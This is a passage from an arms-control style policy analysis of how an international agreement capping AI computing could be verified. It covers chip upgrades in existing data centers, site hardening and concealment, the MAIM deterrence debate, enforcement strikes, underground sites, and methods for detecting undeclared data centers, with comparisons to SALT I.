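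Limiting only the number of chips would cause the opposite problem, because it would favor whichever country had better chips and push both countries toward larger ones. Epoch expects Horinger's Building 6 to open in February 2028 and to hold about 76,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips, which would add 37,000 H100-equivalents. Each Ascend 950 would therefore count for about half an H100, while Nvidia's B200 counts for more than two.

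Operations per second come closest to what negotiators would want to limit, but an agreement would have to define the term. Chips run faster with less precise numbers, and manufacturers often quote a rate that assumes the chip can skip half the arithmetic, which doubles the figure. Epoch uses the rate for 8-bit numbers and halves the advertised figure where it relies on that assumption. Without an agreed convention, two governments could read the same data sheet and disagree by a factor of two, as the SALT negotiators nearly did over what "10-15 percent" applied to.

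### New chips in an old building

Suppose a building has 100 megawatts of IT power, and its owner replaces the chips but keeps the walls, the cooling and the electricity supply. Epoch's method gives the number of chips the building can hold:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)

The factor of 1.14 covers networking and other equipment. Nvidia rates its standard eight-chip servers at up to 6.5 kilowatts for the A100, 10.2 for the H100 and about 14.3 for the B200. An H100 server needs 1.28 kilowatts per chip, or 1.45 including the other equipment, so 100 megawatts will run about 69,000 H100s. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated speed gives the building's total computing capacity.

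| Chip | Server power per chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second, per chip | Chips in the building | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.81 kW | 624 | 108,000 | 34,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 1.28 kW | 1,979 | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| B200 (2024) | 1.79 kW | 4,500 | 49,000 | 112,000 |

Replacing H100s with B200s raises the building's capacity by about 62 percent. Replacing A100s, the chips Yandex has said its supercomputers use, would more than triple it. Floor area and power stay the same and the number of chips falls by more than half, so an inspector checking a limit on any of the three would find no violation. These figures use peak rates, which real workloads don't reach, but the B200 result fits Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene, which works out to about 124,000 H100-equivalents per 100 megawatts.

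The work would be hard to spot. The new servers produce more heat per rack, so crews might have to install new pipes, but they would do that indoors. Epoch judges whether a building is running partly from the blur of moving fans and the vapor above the cooling towers, so a complete shutdown might be visible, but an owner could avoid one by replacing the servers one hall at a time. Epoch also infers the type of chip largely from what the owner was buying when the building opened, so its estimate could stay at the old level long after the swap.

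If an agreement blocked new buildings, owners would have a strong motive to put new chips in their old ones, since money meant for construction could go to chips instead. In Epoch's cost model, servers and networking for 100 megawatts cost about $2.6 billion, and the building and its utilities cost another $1.2 billion.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for computing every 7. Computing per megawatt at the largest sites has therefore doubled about every 23 months. At that rate, the computing allowed under a fixed power limit would grow about sixfold over five years, the term of the *Interim Agreement*. This estimate is uncertain because it uses little more than two years of data and the two records come from different sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that computing per megawatt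 at that campus will rise 2.7 times by the third quarter of 2028, which is a faster rate.

SALT I allowed the Soviets to put the SS-19 into old silos, and an AI agreement that copied Article IV's "modernization and replacement" would similarly allow an owner to put more powerful chips into an existing data center. To prevent this, the drafters would have to treat modernization and replacement separately. An owner could modernize the building freely but replace chips only if the site stayed within its declared operations per second. That would still allow the owner to replace broken chips or install fewer, faster ones.

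### Where protection and capacity overlap

Even with that distinction, some protective work would look like expansion or make expansion easier.

**A net over rooftop chillers.** Chillers, the units that cool the water for the servers, are the main clue to a site's power, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* stresses how hard they are to hide. The fans might still be countable through a wide-mesh drone net, but not through a camouflage net. Judge recommends overhead nets because they hinder aerial reconnaissance, and the Russian guidelines call for making sites less visible. A rule against concealment that depends on intent, as SALT I's did, would work badly here because the owner could truthfully say that the net was meant to confuse a third country's drones, not the other party's satellites.

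The better test is whether an analyst can still count the equipment. Chillers need a lot of air, so the owner can't seal them under concrete, which helps the analyst. An agreement could allow nets above a certain mesh size and ban solid or camouflaged covers over cooling equipment. Camouflage on the rest of the building would do less harm, since the other party already knows where a declared site is.

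**A concrete hall for backup generators** would protect equipment that is easy to damage and essential once the grid fails. It would also hide the generators, which help analysts estimate the site's power, and add floor area that could hold servers instead. The Soviet launch-control silos posed the same problem. An analyst could look for the chilled water and thick power cables that servers need, or the fuel tanks, exhaust stacks and large air intakes that generators need. Such halls are already fairly normal. Horinger has an enclosure for its generators, and Chinese operators often put substations inside buildings. An exemption for current practices, like the one in SALT I, would cover these and leave American analysts with less to count than Chinese ones. It would be fairer to allow the halls on both sides but require the owner to declare the generators' total output.

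**Spare cooling.** An owner who expects to lose chillers in an attack may install extra ones. If a 100-megawatt building gets 50% more chillers, Epoch's formula will put it at 150 megawatts, although nothing inside has changed. The owner could later use the spare cooling for another 50 megawatts of chips, or about 56,000 H100-equivalents if they were B200s. But banning spare chillers would rule out one of the more useful forms of hardening. The limit should instead apply to whichever input is scarcest. If the substation and on-site power plants can supply only enough for 100 megawatts of chips, extra chillers can't support more. This rule stops working once the owner duplicates the power supply too, and then only a count of the chips will show whether the owner has added capacity.

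A temporary construction cover over a data center hides less of importance than the Minuteman shelters did, because the permanent roof already hides the chips. But it can hide new cooling or electrical equipment, or the start of an extension. How long the cover stays up matters more than its size. Epoch assumes that fitting out a finished building with AI servers takes about three months, so a four-week limit on covers would expose most large projects before they were complete. Crews could get around that limit by putting the cover back up a day later, so the rule should cap the total number of days a site can be covered each year.

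### What the checks would give away

These remedies would require owners to reveal what they now keep private. Limits on covers would reveal the least, because they expose only equipment that satellites could see before the work began. They would mainly make the work less convenient for the owner and, in wartime, somewhat less safe for the crews.

Advance notice of construction has greater drawbacks. A useful notice would include which part of the site the owner plans to strengthen, how long the work will take, and how many chillers, generators and transformers the site will have before and afterward. It would also reveal to the other government where the site is weak and when its roof will be open. Countries at peace can tolerate this, especially if they exchange notices in private, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with compliance questions under SALT I. A country under attack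 would worry about leaks. Yandex opened a new site after the October strikes and did not disclose its location.

A chip inventory would reveal much more, because it would list the number and type of chips in each building. A rival could use this to estimate how large a model the country could train and how quickly. For countries under sanctions, the inventory could also expose their suppliers. The Russian technology expert Mikhail Klimarev told Reuters that importers use indirect routes and first have to find a seller who isn't afraid of sanctions. Serial numbers would help Washington trace those sellers. Omitting the numbers would protect the suppliers but make it easier to show inspectors the same chips at two sites. The inventory need not include the chips' users, which American companies often keep secret, because a limit on capacity applies regardless of who rents it.

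Visits would provide some check on the inventory. They would also show foreign inspectors the thickness of the walls, the cable routes and the position of the backup equipment, the details an attacker would most want. The owner could reveal less by admitting inspectors only to a few server halls chosen at random and covering everything else on the way. If an owner had secretly re-equipped a quarter of the halls at a large site, checking five at random would catch at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 percent. Checking ten would raise it to 94 percent. The inspectors would have to open some servers, because a server with an old label could contain new chips.

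Two governments that refused inventories and visits could still freeze data centers' power and monitor their chillers, but better chips would steadily increase the computing done with that power. To hold computing constant at the recent pace of improvement, they would have to cut the power limit by about 30 percent a year. Any owner who had not bought new chips would then have to switch off working machines, so the cuts would encourage owners to buy the more efficient chips whose effect the cuts were meant to offset.

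## Whether protected data centers make an agreement more stable

SALT I could tolerate hard silos because a government that expects its missiles to survive an attack has less reason to launch them on a false alarm. This argument doesn't automatically apply to data centers, which don't launch missiles. Researchers disagree about whether protecting data centers would calm rivals or alarm them. Most of them are writing about an unrestricted race to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work), so their arguments need some adjusting to fit an agreement that limits computing.

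### Protection as reassurance

The case for protecting data centers starts from the risk of preventive attack, in which a state strikes a rival now because it fears being much weaker later. Karl Mueller of RAND discusses this risk in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match or beat people across a broad range of tasks. The idea of such an attack has already reached public debate. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI hazards, records a proposal that critics called reckless.

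For an agreement with declared sites, the argument would run as follows:

1. A government that fears a rival's AI may attack the rival's data centers.
2. It will hold back if the attack would probably fail and would cost a lot to attempt.
3. Protection makes failure more likely without giving the owner new weapons.
4. An owner that feels safe at its declared sites has less reason to hide or bury others.

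Mueller supports the second and third premises, with some reservations. He points out that if an attack costs almost nothing, a slim chance of success may be enough to justify it. Walls should therefore deter an expensive missile strike better than they deter cheap sabotage. The owner also has to pay for protection in advance, while the attacker can look for whatever remains exposed, including power plants, chip factories and researchers. But Mueller thinks most protective measures give the owner little offensive power, so they needn't make a rival feel less secure.

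The fourth premise matters most to an agreement and has the least support. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, who is also at RAND, proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs. Mazarr would back up the promise by making such attacks unlikely to succeed, through steps that include hardening, concealing and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure. Without an agreement, an owner can sensibly do all of these. But an agreement that permits hardening in return for openness depends on owners treating hardening as a substitute for concealment. Russia's response to the drone strikes of 2026 is discouraging because it combined shielding with secrecy.

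Protection is easier to justify against countries outside the agreement. A promise between the United States and China would not have stopped the Iranian drones that hit Amazon's data centers. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that Russia might also have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete.

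Mazarr's plan also depends on how quickly AI improves. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would tempt a rival to strike. He concedes that one profound threshold could change this. If a rival expected a sudden jump, the construction period would be especially dangerous, because the site would be easier to destroy before crews finished protecting it.

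Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to make its AI sector more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. They say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI. The strategy could make a race safer, but it doesn't settle how much protection would be compatible with a limit on computing.

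### Restraint through vulnerability

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage. They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical damage. A state that knows this has a reason not to make such a bid. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

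Delaney reduces the prediction to three premises and gives each a probability, assuming the ones before it hold:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. They are one researcher's guesses, but they help show which premise hardening would affect. Delaney says the third premise could fail if the United States continued its work in hardened underground data centers or spread training across many sites. If this halved the third probability, the total would fall to about 13 percent. It would probably fall further, since China would be less willing to start a confrontation it expected to lose.

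Hendrycks and colleagues therefore call for formal understandings against fortifying AI projects. They argue that moving data centers underground would be slow and costly, and they compare this restraint to the ABM Treaty. That treaty left most of each country exposed to retaliation, while the *Interim Agreement* let each side harden the missiles that would retaliate. Data centers under MAIM are like the exposed cities, whereas Mazarr treats them more like missile silos.

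In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics with a narrower objection, which covers only hardening that other states could see as "a drastic escalation". They argue that a state that hardened its project while refusing transparency and negotiations would confirm its belligerent intentions. This objection does not rule out a drone screen at a declared site. They also wrote before the attacks of 2026, which gave every owner an ordinary reason to build one.

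Some critics doubt that MAIM would restrain anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later summarized their objections. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that neither would have reliable enough intelligence to know when to strike, so each would watch the other with growing suspicion, which they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In their view, a state might race anyway, because stopping would mean giving up the same program it would lose to sabotage.

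Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't have to end a project to be useful. It can slow the project, make the owner spend money on defenses, and signal that stronger measures may follow. They add that a threat can deter without an exact threshold, as American threats to answer destructive cyberattacks seem to have done. This is a good defense of limited sabotage, but it doesn't show that either government could carry out a large conventional campaign against a nuclear-armed rival, or that the rival would believe a threat to do so.

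Hardening does little harm to MAIM if the RAND critics are right that the threat of a large conventional attack wasn't restraining anyone. But if states can sabotage today's projects, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, hardening would remove a source of restraint. The evidence on individual sites favors Hendrycks and Khoja. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centers as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. However, a country has many data centers, so the RAND critics could still be right about a whole national program.

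*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that restraint through sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and has enough ability to disrupt them. An agreement with declared sites would improve visibility, but hardening would make disruption more difficult. An increase in one doesn't fully make up for a decrease in the other. A government that can see a violation but can't stop it may be more frightened than one that knows less.

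Physical hardening still leaves data centers open to sabotage by cyberattack. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want data centers to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who can use cyberattacks are less likely to resort to missiles. If a bunker could withstand every conventional weapon, a rival whose cyberattacks had failed would be left with only the most severe options on his list, which are nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across much of the United States.

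### Enforcement against a hardened site

Under SALT I, a government that found an illegal silo could complain or withdraw, but it had no right to destroy the silo. Hardening didn't interfere with either response.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes much further. It is a sample treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and its drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. Article XII lets a party take "protective actions" against any state or group if there is credible evidence that the target is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and using military force to disable or destroy AI hardware.

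Such action must be necessary and proportionate, and it is meant as a last resort. Except in emergencies, measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, name its targets and say what would make it stop. The other parties agree not to retaliate against measured action, and an international council reviews each case afterward. A country that leaves the treaty can still be a target.

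The draft has no rules on hardening or burial. It requires owners to gather their chips in declared sites that inspectors can reach, so every party would also know where to aim. An owner could follow these rules and still build a very strong roof. If the owner later broke the treaty, the other parties would need heavier weapons or more strikes, with a greater risk of killing people nearby or starting a war. They might reasonably decide not to attack. The violator could foresee this, so the roof would weaken the deterrent even if nobody attacked.

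A large data center can also break the rules faster than anyone could organize an attack. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and rates an H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second. A 100-megawatt building with 69,000 H100s, running at an assumed 40 percent of that speed, would reach the limit in:

10²⁴ ÷ (69,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 37,000 seconds, or about 10 hours

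At the same efficiency, about 160 H100s would need six months, which is how long Colby thought it would take to put a missile in a III-X silo. A group of 16, the largest the draft lets owners keep undeclared, would need about five years. So the parties can't rely on bombing to prevent a first illegal training run at a large site, whether or not the building is hardened.

Attackers might still have time to prevent superintelligence, though nobody knows how much computing it would take. In a reply to David Abecassis, Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Abecassis thinks automated research could move so far within days or weeks that rivals would have no time to respond. If the process takes months, attackers could keep even a hardened site shut by repeatedly hitting its power and cooling, but if it takes days,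 they might be too late to stop even an ordinary building. Hardening makes the most difference in between, when there is time for one strike but not for a long campaign.

### How a data center differs from a silo

A rival that leaves a hardened data center alone may fall behind, because the owner can keep training models there and copy them to other sites. A hardened silo doesn't create this problem, since the missile inside becomes no more powerful while it sits there.

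Hard silos reduce the pressure on a government to launch its missiles before it loses them. The owner of a data center isn't under the same pressure, because it can't launch a data center, although it can copy the models elsewhere. Hardening therefore offers little of this benefit for most data centers. A data center that runs military communications is an exception, because a government that expected to lose it might act early in a crisis. Protecting that site could reduce the pressure, but the owner could also use the site's chips to train new models.

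Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ in structure and say their case rests on the particular features of AI. Mazarr's comparison with secure retaliation is also imperfect. If China destroyed an American data center, the United States would retaliate with its existing forces, which hardening the data center would not protect. Mueller thinks these forces may already do much to discourage a large attack on American AI.

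Much of the disagreement depends on how much power AI could give one country. James Fearon, in the same volume as Mueller, argues that even AGI probably couldn't give a state high confidence in a disarming strike against well-organized nuclear forces. If he is right, a protected data center is more like a protected factory, and rivals can tolerate it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole control of superintelligence might escape nuclear deterrence altogether. In that case, protecting the site where it is being built would look like preparation for domination.

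A limit on computing would make this dispute less important. If a site is too small to produce a decisive advantage quickly, its owner can protect it without frightening a rival very much. The limit should therefore come before any general permission to harden sites. If hardening were permitted first, owners could fortify large sites while the parties were still negotiating the limit, and rivals would have a reason to attack before the work was finished.

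### Which protection each position could accept

None of these authors gives a list of acceptable building work, but their arguments suggest one.

| Protection | Mazarr's resilience | MAIM | Enforcement by force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets and walls against drones | Accepts | Could accept | Could accept |
| Spare transformers and cooling | Accepts | Could accept some | Needs repeated strikes |
| Defenses against a major air attack | Accepts | Probably rejects | Much harder |
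| Deep burial | Accepts | Rejects | May need the heaviest weapons |
| Dispersal over many sites | Accepts | Weakens the threat | Harder; the draft treaty restricts it |

Drone protection is the easiest kind to agree on. A net or a wall can stop a small explosive but not a major power's missiles, so it protects the owner from third countries while doing little to weaken MAIM or enforcement. Mueller warns that a state can't fully combine "protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure", but it can have some of both if the attackers it fears are weaker than the rival it wants to reassure.

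Location could also help. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting data centers in remote places, which Delaney explains would reduce both the loss of life from sabotage and the risk of escalation. It would also fit the draft treaty's instruction to limit harm to civilians. But an owner trying to deter attack might prefer a site near civilians, since Mueller notes that placing likely targets there can make a state's threat to retaliate more believable. An agreement meant to keep enforcement possible would have to discourage this, even though building beside a city involves no physical hardening.

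Defenses against a major air attack are more difficult to regulate than walls because many of them are mobile. Interceptor missiles on trucks could reach a data center within days, even after inspectors had confirmed that its roof was thin. Interceptors near a data center might also be there to defend a nearby city or air base. A limit on hardening could therefore keep a building weak without guaranteeing that the other parties could destroy it when they needed to.

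## New and underground data centers and the duty to declare them

An agreement on AI computing could ban new capacity, require governments to declare it, or forbid them to hide it. These rules are separate, so a government that may build as much as it likes can still have to report what it builds. SALT I banned additional silos and deliberate concealment but contained no general duty to declare.

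### Why silos needed no declaration

SALT I did not need declarations because satellites could spot a new silo while crews were digging it. The two governments agreed on a data base only when they signed SALT II in June 1979. An accompanying memorandum recorded 1,054 American and 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers. Each side was to report changes to the other at every regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission, at least twice a year. The treaty never entered into force, so reporting changes never became a legal duty.

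The Soviet figure was a useful check on American intelligence. By then the Soviet Union had reached its ceiling of 950 submarine launchers, which required it to retire 210 older launchers, nearly all of them for ICBMs. Subtracting 210 from the American estimate of 1,618 in 1972 gives 1,408, only ten more than the Soviets reported. The extra ten may have been launch-control silos that American analysts had mistaken for launchers.

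The data base gave totals for each type of weapon but no locations, which each side could find from its own satellite images. Governments could not rely on such images to find data centers, because an owner can fit out an existing warehouse without digging, and a finished data hall can look much like other large buildings. A ban on new capacity would therefore need a register of sites and their locations.

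A duty to declare would also make violations easier to prove. In the III-X case, the United States had to work out what the Soviet silos were for, which took about four years. If governments had to declare every data center above a certain size, an accuser would only have to show that an undeclared one existed and was large enough, not what it was used for. But a register wouldn't prove that a declared site held only what its owner reported.

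### Whether burial is concealment

Analysts can count missile silos even though they are underground, so depth alone is a poor test of whether a site is concealed. In 2021, researchers using public sources found 320 new silos in China, as Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky*.

Underground data centers are harder to assess than silos because the size of the hole is a poor guide to the capacity inside. A silo held one missile, so the number of silos limited how many missiles were ready to launch. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That would fit in a tunnel 10 meters wide and 200 meters long. An old mine could hold one such data center or many, and its entrance might look the same either way.

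Analysts face a similar problem at Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground complex in Iran. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* summarizes a study of the site that the Center for Strategic and International Studies published in September 2026. Satellite images showed new construction and crews reinforcing the site, but analysts had to infer from the absence of high-security vehicles and radiation that it was not yet processing nuclear material. Satellites can find a buried site and track construction, but they give only indirect evidence of what happens inside.

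Putting a declared data center underground hides little more than an ordinary roof would, provided its power lines and cooling outlets stay visible. Failing to declare it would itself be a violation, so nobody would have to prove why the owner buried it.

### Underground data centers today

Companies already run data centers in old mines and bunkers. *Underground AI Data Centers*, an article on the telecommunications trade site TeckNexus, reports a quiet revival of such places, which attract customers because they are physically secure and their temperatures are stable. Its example is Iron Mountain's WPA-1, in a former limestone mine in western Pennsylvania.

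Norway has at least two well-known underground data centers, Lefdal Mine Datacenter in a former olivine mine and Green Mountain in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger. Both use cold fjord water for cooling. In Stockholm, the internet company Bahnhof keeps servers in Pionen, a Cold War civil-defense shelter.

The owners advertise these sites, so a rule that treated building underground as evidence of cheating would wrongly implicate ordinary businesses. All four sites opened before the AI boom and began with ordinary storage and hosting, although TeckNexus connects the revival to that boom. They show that running computers underground is practical, but they are much weaker evidence that one of the largest AI sites could run there.

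### What 100 megawatts of heat reveals

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb much of it for long, so the owner of an underground site has to carry it out with water or air. For water, the necessary flow is:

flow = heat ÷ (density × specific heat × temperature rise)

A 100-megawatt site that warms its cooling water by 10°C needs:

100,000,000 W ÷ (1,000 kg/m³ × 4,186 J/kg°C × 10°C) ≈ 2.4 cubic meters per second

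That is about 207,000 cubic meters a day, which the owner could draw from a river or the sea and return 10 degrees warmer. Evaporation uses far less water, because turning a kilogram of water into vapor absorbs about 2.45 million joules:

100,000,000 W ÷ 2,450,000 J/kg ≈ 41 kg per second, or about 3,500 cubic meters a day

Cooling towers work this way, and in cold weather they often give off visible plumes. An owner who used only air, and let it warm by the same 10 degrees, would have to move more than 8,000 cubic meters every second, which would require large ventilation shafts or rows of fans.

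A large underground site therefore needs visible equipment on the surface or a substantial flow of warm water. Either can help an analyst estimate the site's power, but neither shows what is using the electricity, since a metal smelter or a cryptocurrency mine may also run day and night. An analyst also can't tell from the heat which type of chip the site uses, and the type can change its computing capacity more than threefold.

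How easily a satellite can detect a data center's heat depends on where the heat is released. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* tells investors that the company's thermal images can show when a data center starts operating. SatVu sells these images, so this is a marketing claim, but it is plausible for a site with rooftop chillers.

Heat in water is harder to detect. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculate that a 150-megawatt site in a calm lake would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C if summer layering kept the heat near the surface. On most open coasts, currents would dilute the warming to less than the sea's natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant was rated at about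 5,900 megawatts and released its water at the surface.

### Finding an undeclared site

The 2024 survey *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, listed satellites, power records and whistleblowers among the ways to find secret data centers. That year Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use because they show little about chips or power consumption. Researchers have since studied how small a site can be before each method stops working.

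Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight proposals and estimated how visible data centers of different sizes would be if their owners did not try to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Chance of finding it by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | Good |
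| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | Close to none |

The 10-megawatt threshold depends on cooling equipment looking out of place beside a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is suspicious. The power figures are rounded, and 10,000 H100s would need closer to 15 megawatts with the overheads in Epoch AI's method.

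The evidence for the threshold comes from one image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four smaller ones, between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The four misses show that small sites can go undetected, but they are too few to establish an exact limit.

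The threshold also works only if someone looks in the right place. The Federation of American Scientists judges that public satellite images are better for following the construction of known data centers than for finding unknown ones. Its study covered large sites, of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

Power records can narrow the search. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, suggests looking for unusually high power consumption and then sending inspectors. Scher and colleagues (2025) note that electricity data are generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so governments can share them more easily. They also think it unlikely that any large data center currently gets its power through buried transmission lines, which would be harder to spot.

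But 10 megawatts is not an unusual load. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above that level, which is probably an undercount. Factories, hospitals and universities can use as much power. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts.

False alarms become a serious problem when hidden sites are rare. Suppose one hidden data center stands among 10,000 buildings, and a satellite test detects 90 percent of data centers but wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings. It will wrongly flag about 100 buildings, so any one flagged building has less than a 1 percent chance of being the hidden site. A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged buildings, would wrongly flag about one. A building flagged twice would then have about a 45 percent chance of being the hidden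 site.

That improvement requires the two tests' errors to be unrelated. Errors from cooling equipment and electricity use aren't quite unrelated, because a hospital with big chillers also uses a lot of electricity. Chip records or a report from an employee would be a better second source of evidence.

### Chip records and people

Governments can track new chips more easily than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all the most advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use. If inspectors followed each new chip from the factory to a declared site, those searching for hidden sites would mostly need to look for chips sold before the agreement.

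Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That last figure is their judgment, and it gives only a loose limit on secret computing. A million chips could fill many data centers large enough for satellites to find, or far more that are too small to find.

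Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. By September 2026 Epoch AI had mapped 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing. The rest may not be secret, since Epoch is still looking, but public research could not yet support a complete register.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from checking known ones. It studies rules for projects that use thousands of chips over several months. It treats satellite images as a supplement and relies more on monitoring devices, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programs need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large project needs builders, electricians, engineers and suppliers, so it has more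 potential informants than a small one.

Underwater data centers show the value of watching construction. Teague and colleagues think a government could train a large model on the seabed if it accepted great cost and delay. The site might be almost undetectable by satellite once running. Building it would be easier to notice, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need.

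Ships would then have to return for maintenance. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. Staff can walk into a mine to deal with such failures, which is a main reason Teague and colleagues consider underground sites a more likely way around an agreement. They think disguising data centers as ordinary industrial buildings would be easier still. A rule that singled out underground sites would therefore miss what may be the more practical way to cheat.

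Concealment weakens all these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the largest to be hard to hide. On the same assumptions as before, a site with 10,000 H100s would reach the sample treaty's training limit in about three days. A site with 1,000 would take about a month, and satellites would probably miss it even if nobody hid it.

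### What the draft treaties require

The sample treaty in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has a much more detailed register than SALT II. Each government would have 120 days to move every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. It would report the chips' location, type, number and network connections, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

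The draft copies SALT I's ban on deliberate concealment but drops the exemption for current construction practices. A separate clause requires chips to be gathered into declared sites and forbids governments to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign" chips to evade the requirement. This clause might matter more in practice, because chips are easier to move than buildings.

Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously, with methods such as cameras and power measurements. If they could not tell whether the chips were doing forbidden work, the owner would have to switch them off. For a suspected undeclared site, a majority of a 15-member council could order a challenge inspection, and the host government would have to grant access within 24 hours. Inspectors could stop vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, which would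 let inspectors follow up good leads but not search thousands of buildings.

Other proposals would regulate only larger sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* would require licenses for sites from 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100 chips at 16-bit speed. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require them from 10¹⁸, or about 1,000 chips. Satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 chips or more, which is well above both thresholds and about 600 times the sample treaty's.

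A low threshold can still be useful, since most owners may comply and anyone who finds an undeclared site has found a violation. But the drafters shouldn't assume that satellites will be enough to enforce it. Two of the eight proposals, including Aguirre's, contain no measures for finding hidden capacity.

### Concealment bans with more than two parties

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, searched an Uppsala University database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 for precedents. They found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties. They conclude that protecting national technical means in a multilateral AI treaty would be new.

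That conclusion is too strong. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had 22 original parties, and its Article XV banned both interference and concealment. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, also bans interference. The database may omit these clauses or classify them differently.

For most of the period, only a few countries had good satellites, so such clauses were most useful to the United States and the Soviet Union. Small countries in an AI agreement could now buy commercial images, but they would probably still depend on larger countries for other intelligence. The sample treaty addresses this by having an international agency collect what governments find.

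Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that inspectors came from the other party in 95 percent of bilateral cases and from an institution in about half of multilateral ones. Their analysis came from a two-day research event, so it is best read as a first look at the data. The result makes sense, though, because two governments can inspect each other, but a hundred parties would need thousands of separate arrangements to do the same.

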